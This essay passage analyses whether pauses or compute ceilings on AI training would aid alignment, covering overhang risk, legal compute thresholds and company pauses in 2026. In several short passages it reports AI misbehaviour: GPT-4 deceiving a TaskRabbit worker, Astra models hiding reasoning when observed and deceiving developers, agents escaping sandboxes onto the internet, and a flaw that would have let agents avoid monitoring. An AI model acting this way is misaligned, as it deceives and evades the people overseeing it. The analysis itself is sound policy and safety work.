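On this argument, too little time could be fatal, even if a great deal of time would not be enough either. Carlsmith therefore asks how quickly the risk would fall during a delay, compared with the other dangers people would face in that time. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by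 at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today.

If somebody will eventually build superintelligence, the starting level of risk hardly matters to this test. A 99 per cent risk that research could not reduce would give no reason to wait. Nick Bostrom reached a stricter conclusion in 2026 from a similar model that counts only people now alive. He generally supports a delay of a few years at most, once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. Carlsmith objects that Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high and that his model leaves out future generations.

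Carlsmith thinks research could easily lower the risk fast enough for several years, though perhaps not for decades, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. He offers this as an intuition and doesn't measure how much a year of research lowers the risk. His test also gives governments a reason to end a delay before anyone has proved that AI is safe, once another year of research would lower the risk too little.

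### What a hold would add

A made-up example shows what else the argument depends on. Suppose alignment research makes one unit of progress this year, with today's models, and two units next year, with better ones. If superintelligence then arrives, researchers will have made three units in total.

Now suppose that governments first hold capability at today's level for three years. Researchers make one unit of progress in each, the original two years follow as before, and the total is six. More generally,

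extra progress = (h × r) − L

where h is the length of the hold in years, r is the progress per year during it, and L is the progress lost afterwards if development then goes faster than it would have done.

| Case | Progress during the hold | Progress afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | none | 3 | 3 |
| Three-year hold, nothing else changes | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Each year of the hold yields half as much as the last | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
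| Development speeds up afterwards and the final year disappears | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The final year disappears, and research during the hold runs at a third of its normal rate because researchers leave | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the last case is worse than having no hold. If research continues at the normal rate, the hold helps unless it eliminates the entire later period. If research falls to a third of that rate, losing one unit later cancels the gain. The two objections are therefore much stronger together than alone.

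Supporters have to argue that researchers would stay productive without more capable models and that most of the later period would remain. Belrose's claim that researchers had little left to learn from GPT-4 implies that r was close to zero in 2023. People who worry about an overhang expect L to be large.

A government would also have to compare the total with the amount of research that alignment requires, which nobody knows. If alignment takes five units, the three-year hold makes the difference between failure and success. If it takes two, the hold only delays the benefits of AI. If it takes 20, the hold would have to last 17 years at one unit a year.

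### Waiting for a more useful moment

Better models should make alignment research more productive, so it might be better to delay a pause until they exist. In the example, a three-year pause during the second year, when research yields two units annually, would add six units and bring the total to nine. This reasoning underlies the "surgical pause" debated in September 2023. Lukas Gloor (2023) had answered a version of it that May in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*.

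People who wanted to wait spoke of a "crunch time", when the models would be almost frightening, the strategic situation would be clear and politicians would be ready to act. Gloor replied that somebody would have to notice when it began, and that it might have begun already. Politicians had started to listen after ChatGPT came out. Researchers had a reasonable idea of what kind of system might become dangerous. GPT-4 had deceived a freelancer on TaskRabbit to get past a captcha, a test that websites use to block bots.

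He also argued that nobody can stay in crunch time for long. Algorithms keep improving even under a perfect limit on compute, so governments can gain time near the point of danger only by slowing down before they reach it. Slowing too late would be an irreversible mistake, whereas slowing too early might still turn out fine.

The example shows how much the risk of acting too late matters. Suppose that a government that waits has a probability p of acting at the right moment, and otherwise gets no hold at all. Its expected total is

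9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p

A hold now gives six units, so waiting is better only if p is more than one half. A government that has struggled to pass any AI law for years might doubt that it could act within a few months of a warning.

Gloor also cites Paul Christiano's point that the number of alignment researchers was growing faster than the field of machine learning. If so, alignment progress per year could rise during a hold even though the models stayed the same. It could also fall, since some people join alignment research because new models alarm or interest them.

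Gloor concedes that GPT-3 made alignment research much more useful, so the field might now be further ahead if someone had spent billions of dollars to train it years earlier. He guesses that most alignment researchers expect more capable models to help them, and suggests asking them how large they think the effect is.

Three and a half years later, his timing looks early, because researchers would have spent a three-year freeze from May 2023 studying GPT-4. Politicians' interest in AI risk has also grown, though he feared it might fade. But anyone who still prefers to wait has to answer his question about what sign they are waiting for, and few signs would be clearer than the Hugging Face attack.

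### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei now believes that another year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce alignment risk. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own, and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or hacking. He writes that studying their alignment risks felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

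According to The Indian Express, Amodei would use the time for alignment, testing, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and what he calls operational excellence. In the example's terms, he thinks, as Belrose did, that r was close to zero in 2023, but he thinks it is high today.

The comparison with bacteria is exaggerated. By 2023, researchers could already use language models for some alignment experiments, including experiments with debate, as Gloor notes, and GPT-4's lie about the captcha was at least a small example of deception. But that one lie gave researchers much less to study than the records of the Hugging Face attack did.

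Lifland rejects the idea that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. He does not expect AI companies' plans to use AI for safety research to change that, so he wants a much longer slowdown. He and Amodei may disagree less about the first two years than it seems. If those years cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 5, the reduction would be large, as Amodei says, but the remaining risk would still be far higher than anyone accepts in an aircraft.

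Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree more about future systems than about today's. Amodei writes in his November essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that the same approach will work for superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, one or two years of better operations would make the next few models safer without making progress on aligning superintelligence.

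### Models that are harder to monitor

The example assumed that research becomes more productive as models improve. That may no longer be true, because OpenAI's models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. GPT-6 Astra recognises many safety tests and writes down less of its reasoning when it is being observed. If researchers cannot tell whether a model is honest, they have no way to check whether a remedy for dishonesty has worked.

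Suppose that, for this reason, research in the second year yields half a unit instead of two. Without a hold, the total is then 1.5 units. A three-year hold now raises it to 4.5, but the same hold a year later raises it only to 3. Waiting is therefore the worse choice if better models make research harder, the opposite of the result when they make it easier.

Models that are harder to monitor can also teach researchers more. A model that hides its reasoning is an example of the failure they most need to understand, and they could not have studied it before it existed. But Astra already exists, so researchers could still study it during a hold that began now. The case for training an even harder model to learn from is much weaker while they cannot monitor Astra.

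How much extra time would help depends a lot on why models reveal less of their reasoning. If the main cause is how developers train them, developers can probably reverse the trend by changing the training, and extra months would help them find out which changes work. If more capable models need to write down less in order to think, developers would have to find another way to see what the models are doing, which could take much longer. OpenAI's statement gives no figures for the decline, so it is hard to say how quickly the problem is growing. Anthropic has begun to assess how major algorithmic advances affect monitorability before it uses them in training, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company that is racing has an obvious reason to skip this check, because it takes time.

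### AI systems as alignment researchers

Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do most of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A hold could then be much shorter. If AI tripled the rate of alignment research, a one-year hold would allow as much research as three years at the present rate.

The rules would have to leave researchers enough computing power to run many copies of a model, and access to models good enough to help with alignment research. A ceiling on training would leave existing models in use, but it would not free many chips if final training runs still took only a small share of research computation.

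Gloor doubts that AI will help much with solving the core of alignment. He expects AI to first speed up the tasks that are easiest to automate, and does not think this will be among them. He attributes this to the problem of delegation, since a researcher who hands over a question has to be able to judge the answer, and an unaligned assistant might give a wrong answer that looks right.

AI did a lot of safety work in the autumn of 2026, but most of the reported results concern security. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its own closed research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how the company had set up its services. Some of these let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw,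 in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Anthropic staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, and Amodei said the number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

Finding these flaws would probably have taken much longer without capable models. But security researchers can easily check such a result, because an agent either reaches the internet or doesn't. They have no equally clear test of whether a model would betray its developers if it became powerful enough to succeed. So far, this evidence fits Gloor's prediction better than Carlsmith's hope, though evidence from security work isn't enough to determine what AI might contribute to alignment.

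AI speeds up capability research too, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest the effect is already large. Automated alignment research would gain on capability research only if developers kept their best models out of capability work while using them for safety. Amodei's waiting period would do this for 60 to 90 days at a time.

### What companies did with their pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026, which gives a partial test of what companies do with extra time. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

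In August, OpenAI went further and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to its announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January.

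| Pause | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026, two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run, which stayed on hold for longer | Smaller-scale training and evaluation |
| OpenAI, September 2026, 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape |
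| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks | Pretraining of the next frontier model, and general release of some newer models | Smaller-scale research and development, and sales of existing models |

OpenAI spent most of the time on containment and monitoring. Help Net Security reports that in August its staff strengthened the closed environments and extended automatic monitoring to more of the company's research. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. Staff also worked on alignment in reinforcement learning for the most capable models. The chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped "safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI's framework required a pause because the company had rated Astra's hacking ability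 as critical, which is separate from alignment.

The September pause was also mainly about security. OpenAI fixed the flaws its agents had found, restricted internet access and resumed on 1 October. Better containment stops a misaligned model from doing harm outside, but the model would still misbehave if it got out. These pauses are therefore good evidence that a few weeks can improve security, but weak evidence about whether they can improve alignment. The summer's alignment work evidently did not prevent the deception that led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, although it is unclear how much of that work went into the model.

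Anthropic's delay is closer to what supporters of a slowdown have in mind. Axios reports that in mid-August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. According to Mynavi News, it has now delayed a training run, though no incident prompted the delay, and will wait beyond January if its safety measures are still inadequate.

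Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are now moving, including some senior technical leaders. If 150 people spend six weeks on this, they do about 17 person-years of work, and many may stay longer. Anthropic is also revising its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks to improve alignment.

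The delay itself may gain very little time. Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though Lifland suspects that the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than it would have had in November. Mathur reports that Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He may be right about how far the delay sets Anthropic back, but the transfer of staff, which raises r in the example and barely changes h, probably does more for alignment than the later date.

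Outsiders can confirm only parts of this. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

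Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for its training run. But the company mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a filing for its share offering on 26 October, and because false statements there carry legal risk, the blog's author believes the schedule did change. He also notes that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The delay had not yet hurt the company in any way that customers could see.

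Outsiders also cannot rely on a company's own safety reports for the missing information. Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball's 2026 newsletter post, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

A better test would measure alignment directly, since dates, staff numbers and repaired software flaws are poor substitutes. Before a pause, a company could list a model's known failures, and outside evaluators could write test cases that the company never sees. After the pause, the evaluators could check how many failures remained, and later whether the fixes still worked in the next, more capable model. That last result would matter most, because the argument for more time is that it would help developers prepare for the next generation of models.

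### Problems that more time might not solve

Some alignment work is ordinary engineering. For example, developers can find and rewrite training tasks that reward cheating, and with more people and time they will fix more of them. Other work may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that sufficient protection would require breakthroughs in alignment science. He could not say how long these would take because the field was so young, and he thought even decades might not be enough.

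More time can still help if researchers need a breakthrough. If they have a constant chance q of making one each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 5 per cent, the chance of a breakthrough is about 10 per cent over two years and 64 per cent over 20. A short pause would probably fail, and even a 20-year ban would have more than a one-in-three chance of failing. Yet if a breakthrough eliminated a 20 per cent risk from AI, the first year would lower the expected risk by one percentage point, enough to pass Carlsmith's test. Someone who thinks researchers are on entirely the wrong track would put q near zero and draw a different conclusion.

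Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, come close to that view. They think people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt to align superintelligence. They would use a halt to enhance human intelligence and then leave the problem to the enhanced people.

Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it and produce the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research. A working copy of a human brain in software could think much faster, but he believes this technology is still far away and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. He also doubts that governments could sustain a pause for decades. He would therefore keep working on real AI systems during any pause, and apply restraint again at each new level of capability rather than expect one long pause to solve the problem.

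OpenAI warns that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, which suggests that they would need time for more than alignment research. A system might faithfully pursue its users' aims but make plans that they cannot follow well enough to judge. They would have to approve whatever it proposed or give up the benefits, and under pressure they would probably approve. OpenAI's limits on superintelligence could rise as people became more able, but the company does not say how that would happen or how long it would take.

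One answer is that people intend to stay in control, so a system that took control from them would not be aligned. An aligned system would explain its plans and wait for permission. This answer applies to a system that could make itself understood but chose not to. However, people might be unable to follow a system's plans even when it explains them as well as it can, and better alignment would not help them understand.

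## Whether a limit on training leads to a sudden jump when it ends

A limit on training helps alignment less if AI development then goes faster than it would have without the limit. Many opponents of limits expect this. While training runs are restricted, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the limit ends, companies could use all of these chips and methods at once, and their models might improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in several. Alignment researchers would then have little time to study models just below the dangerous level, which may be the ones they can learn the most from.

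This unused potential is called an overhang. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) that a ceiling leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and companies can then catch up to where they would have been without it.

Sam Altman used the argument in 2023. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at the company thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, to arrive soon and then improve slowly. Slow improvement would be more likely if AGI arrived early, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this an excuse because Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware.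 In 2025, OpenAI secured deals for up to $1.5 trillion of computing, according to a comment on *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety*.

Altman's conduct does not show that the argument is wrong. It may even have strengthened it, since a ceiling imposed now would leave companies with many more chips than one imposed in 2023 would have. Yudkowsky and Soares also object on their site that using every chip would not guarantee gradual progress. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms that let thousands of copies run on the same hardware.

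### Where the jump would come from

While a ceiling is in force, the stock of chips, the money companies are willing to spend on one run, and the efficiency of their methods can all grow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, much more slowly than the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

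Under a simple ceiling, not much progress in methods builds up unused. Companies can use better methods immediately in the runs they are still allowed, so their models keep improving while the ceiling lasts. These improvements can come quickly. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Methods build up unused only if they need larger runs to work well, or if the government bans them too.

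The rest of the jump depends on chips and money. Suppose the largest training run would have grown fivefold a year, and a government freezes it at its present size for five years. If chip production and budgets grow as they would have done anyway, the largest run that a company could do when the ceiling ends is

5⁵ = 3,125

times as large as the last one it was allowed. More generally,

jump = (g ÷ c)ⁿ

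where g is the yearly growth in the largest run that companies could do, c is the yearly growth in the ceiling, and n is the number of years. For a fixed ceiling, c is 1.

Over five years, cheaper computation contributes only a factor of 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, to the 3,125-fold jump, so companies would have to spend about 840 times as much on a run to make up the rest. A run that cost $500 million at the start would cost about $420 billion at the end. A company might not risk that much on its first large run in five years, and if it spent the same as before, the jump would be only about 3.7-fold.

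If the government also halted chip production, companies could still use more of their existing chips for a single run. A company that spends about a tenth of its research computing budget on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, could train a model with about ten times as much compute by stopping its other research.

| Policy for five years | Largest permitted run at the end (start = 1) | Largest possible run at the end | Jump |
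|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling, with chips and budgets growing as before | 1 | 3,125 | 3,125 times |
| Fixed ceiling, with cheaper chips but the same budget per run | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 times |
| Fixed ceiling, with chip production halted | 1 | 1 to 10 | up to 10 times |
| Ceiling that doubles every year, with chips and budgets growing as before | 32 | 3,125 | 98 times |
| Ceiling that triples every year, with chips and budgets growing as before | 243 | 3,125 | 13 times |

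For comparison, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a best guess that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computation. If that guess is right, a single 3,125-fold jump would cover most of the distance on a logarithmic scale, while 13-fold jumps would cover all of it in nearly four.

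### Whether spending on training has reached its maximum

Companies cannot raise their spending at this rate forever. Gloor distinguishes a ramp-up, when the leading companies spend more and more on each run, from a later period, when they already spend as much as they are willing to and training compute grows mainly because chips get cheaper. He argues that an overhang is a strong objection to a ceiling only if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in that later period.

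Suppose researchers learn most during the last tenfold increase in training compute before a model becomes dangerous. If spending is still rising and compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes about 17 months. If spending has peaked and compute grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year, it takes nearly nine years. A ceiling imposed before the peak would postpone the rise in spending, and when the ceiling ended, companies might raise spending fast enough to make the same tenfold increase in one year. Researchers would lose about eight years of useful work if the increase would otherwise have taken nine years, but only about five months if it would have taken 17 months.

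The difference between the two periods is smaller when better algorithms are also counted. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, companies achieve the equivalent of a tenfold increase in training compute in about 10 months while spending is rising, and in about 20 months after it peaks. Researchers would still lose more time to a sudden jump in the later period, but the difference would be months rather than years.

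Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, which suggests that companies were still ramping up spending when they last published enough to tell. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years should therefore worry less about an overhang. Gloor thinks opponents of a ceiling must either be very confident that dangerous AI is further off, or have a reason to accept probable disaster if dangerous AI comes soon in exchange for a better chance if it comes late. He doubts the second position because he thinks slowing too late is the worse mistake.

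### How fast companies could catch up

The 3,125 measures how much larger a training run could be, not how much better the resulting model would be or how soon a company could train it. Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. Companies might jump straight to where they would have been without the ceiling, or they might resume at the old rate and stay five years behind. He expects something in between. One way to think about this is to ask how good a model OpenAI could have trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 used. The more GPT-4 depended on lessons from earlier and smaller models, the fewer steps companies could skip after a pause.

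Companies would also have grown less under the limit. AI products earn money that pays for larger runs, attract researchers, and help those researchers work faster. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, adds that a pause would reduce demand for chips, so manufacturers would invest less in production. When the limit ended, companies would have to rebuild their teams and tools as well as buy hardware.

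A commenter on the essay replied that a three-year pause could allow runs using 32,000 times as much effective compute: 64 times from better chips, another 64 from better methods, and eight from higher spending. The figure for chips assumes that they improve fourfold a year; at 1.3 times a year, they would contribute only 2.2 times. The commenter also argued that customers would keep buying chips to run existing models. That point is stronger now, because companies with hundreds of millions of users would have reason to keep building data centres under a ceiling on training, and could later use them for larger runs.

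The jump would take longer if the data centres had not already been built. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large order of chips takes about half a year to arrive and a new data centre usually takes one to two years to build. But a determined company can be much quicker, as xAI was when it built its first Colossus site in 122 days.

The essay argues that whether researchers would lose any time to a jump depends on these delays. If companies would normally have spent two years on the last stretch before superintelligence, and they need 18 months after the pause to use up the overhang, researchers gain the whole length of the pause and lose only six months of that last stretch.

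### Agreements that let chips accumulate

The most serious current version of the argument is in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a response to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", under which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought objects that the plan restricts software progress from about 2030 but lets the world's stock of chips grow. The stock would be about 100 times as large by 2033 and 10,000 times as large by 2040.

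AI systems doing AI research on all those chips are a greater danger here than a single huge training run. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, self-improvement would be 5² = 25 times as fast as if there had been no agreement, and a change that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, self-improvement would be about 600 times as fast, and the same change would take less than a day. Banned methods would also accumulate, because companies would have to publish new algorithms and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all the banned algorithms immediately.

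These speeds extrapolate a rough estimate far beyond anything researchers have observed. Even so, the growing stock of chips could weaken an agreement long before such speeds were possible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two countries in which the follower starts six months behind and compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. That would leave less than half as much time for inspectors to find the secret project and for the leader to respond. The inputs are illustrative, but the catch-up time falls because compute keeps growing while the AI models stay the same.

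Forethought accepts that this matters less to people who already expect disaster. If runaway self-improvement has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, making it 100 times as fast can hardly raise the risk. But if the risk is 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented runaway self-improvement, the plan could create the danger.

### Evidence from history and models

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where an outside cause interrupted a steady trend and rapid growth then brought progress back to the trend. He found no good example.

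The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers made little progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years. The record did not quite return to its old trend before progress paused again. Few people spent much money on the record, so engineers might have adopted jet engines sooner if the technology had been more valuable. A commenter on Heninger's post suggested the American navy between the world wars as another partial case, but the navies of the other great powers showed nothing similar.

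Heninger thinks catch-up growth is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and students lose interest in a banned technology, and suppliers have less reason to improve its parts. People expect little catch-up growth with other technologies, such as nuclear power, where construction costs were falling steeply in the 1960s before stricter regulation pushed them up. Supporters of deregulation hope costs will fall tenfold, whereas a full return to the old trend would reduce them about a millionfold.

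Heninger's data give a reason to doubt that a pause normally leads to a jump, but they are weak evidence about AI. Few of the technologies in the data had a temporary ban that a government later lifted entirely, and none had a main input that millions of customers kept buying for another purpose during the ban.

The evidence from simulations is no firmer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) simulates an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start lowers this to about 70 per cent even if safety research achieves nothing, because companies resume with more compute and spend fewer months with each dangerous AI model in use. A pause that starts after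 about month 13 raises the risk, because an AI model that is already dangerous stays in use for the whole year.

In this model, an overhang is helpful. But the result assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger AI model depends only on how much stronger it is, not on how fast companies get there. People who worry about an overhang think speed matters, and Gan acknowledges that the extra speed could add risk if they are right.

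### Ways to avoid a jump, and what they cost

Stein-Perlman advises governments to decide how a ceiling will end before they impose it, and preferably to raise it gradually or tie it to safety evaluations. In the example, a ceiling that triples every year cuts the jump from 3,125-fold to 13-fold. But it also lets developers train models with 243 times as much compute by the fifth year, whether or not anyone has learned to align them. Researchers would get better models to study, as Belrose wanted, but less time with each. Gloor suggests a rising ceiling with exceptions for larger runs that a commission of experts considers safe and important. These exceptions would require the same reliable tests as a licensing scheme.

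A government could also keep the ceiling fixed for five years and then raise it gradually. If it raised the ceiling fivefold a year, models would improve at the normal pace, but the overhang would remain because the largest possible run would be growing just as fast. To remove the overhang in another five years, the government would have to raise the ceiling 25-fold a year. It would have to accept either unusually rapid growth or a much longer period of control, and companies would press throughout to use chips they had already bought.

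Halting chip production as well would prevent most of the jump, because companies could not quickly build the missing factories. It would also hurt everyone who wanted more computing for other purposes. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains a further objection from the plan's supporters. With plenty of spare compute, countries could ban an efficient but unsafe method, such as having models reason in internal numbers that people cannot read, and use larger models that reason in words instead. Without the extra chips, developers would have to give up some capability or make progress through new methods, which Forethought notes are easier for secret projects to steal.

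Forethought still leans towards halting chip production first, because a government can allow more factories later but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. That seems right if people doubt that an agreement will last, but if they are confident it will, the safer methods that extra chips make possible may be worth more.

The simplest reply is to keep the limit until researchers know how to train larger models safely. A jump cannot happen under a limit that nobody lifts or evades, and Scher and colleagues are prepared to wait decades. But a longer limit would further delay the benefits of AI, and it could still fail. Courts could strike it down, a new government could repeal it, or a rival's breakthrough could frighten leaders into abandoning it. If chips kept accumulating, each extra year would make such a failure more dangerous, so a government that planned to wait decades would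 have much more reason to restrict chip production than one that planned to wait two years.

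## Whether training compute is a good measure of danger

A ceiling on training and many of the milder rules depend on counting the FLOP used to train a model. This count is a good guide to danger only as long as models that take more computation to train are usually more dangerous. Several governments have already written such counts into law, though for a milder purpose than a ban.

### The thresholds in law

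| Law | Level (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models that use biological sequence data | Notify the government, share the results of attack tests, report how the company protects the weights | Revoked in January 2025 |
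| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, with extra duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶, for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

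A company could train a model of any size under these laws, provided it carried out the required duties. SB 1047 came closest to a restriction, because it would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But that prohibition depended on the model's risk, so a larger training run alone would not have violated it.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which activeMind.legal reproduces, training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption that it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI but left those for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

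The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller model may still qualify under the guidelines if it shows "significant generality", which they do not define, while a larger model that only forecasts the weather probably does not.

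The laws also differ in which compute they count. The EU adds up the compute for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SB 1047 would have treated a large model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. These choices can determine whether a law applies. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3 per cent below the EU threshold, so the model would exceed it if the estimate left out a modest amount of compute for generating synthetic data.

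### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve a closer look, mainly because it correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, falls predictably as pretraining compute increases. These relationships are called scaling laws, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. People can do more harm with a more capable model, and they also rely on it more, so its own failures matter more.

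A model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, where early versions scored close to zero and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers only as right or wrong, since a model can get steadily closer to the right answer without scoring any higher. The jump may still matter to a regulator, because a recipe for a weapon works only if it is correct. Compute can therefore indicate which models might have a dangerous new ability, but not which ability or at what point it will appear.

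Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, with little more than multiplication. A cloud company can check the estimate against the chips it rented out, without seeing the customer's data or code. A developer that avoids a threshold by using less compute will usually get a weaker model, which is roughly the regulator's aim.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares small developers. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips would cost about $140 million, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP about $14 million. Few start-ups can afford the larger run, though a well-funded one can afford the smaller.

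Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards a model needs. A government could require some precautions based on compute alone, but it should drop them if they prove unnecessary.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a law should depend on cost and computation or on a model's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon afterwards, argues that a regulator needs both. If the law required dangerous-capability tests for models without first filtering them by compute, every new model would need testing. Start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford the tests, and most of the models tested would have almost no chance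 of being dangerous.

### How models improve without larger training runs

Early critics argued that too many things besides training compute affect capability. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, which sells AI models, draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research laboratory. Developers can also make a model more capable by removing duplicates and poor text from the training data, fine-tuning the finished model, letting it use tools, or inventing a better architecture. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats in images. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

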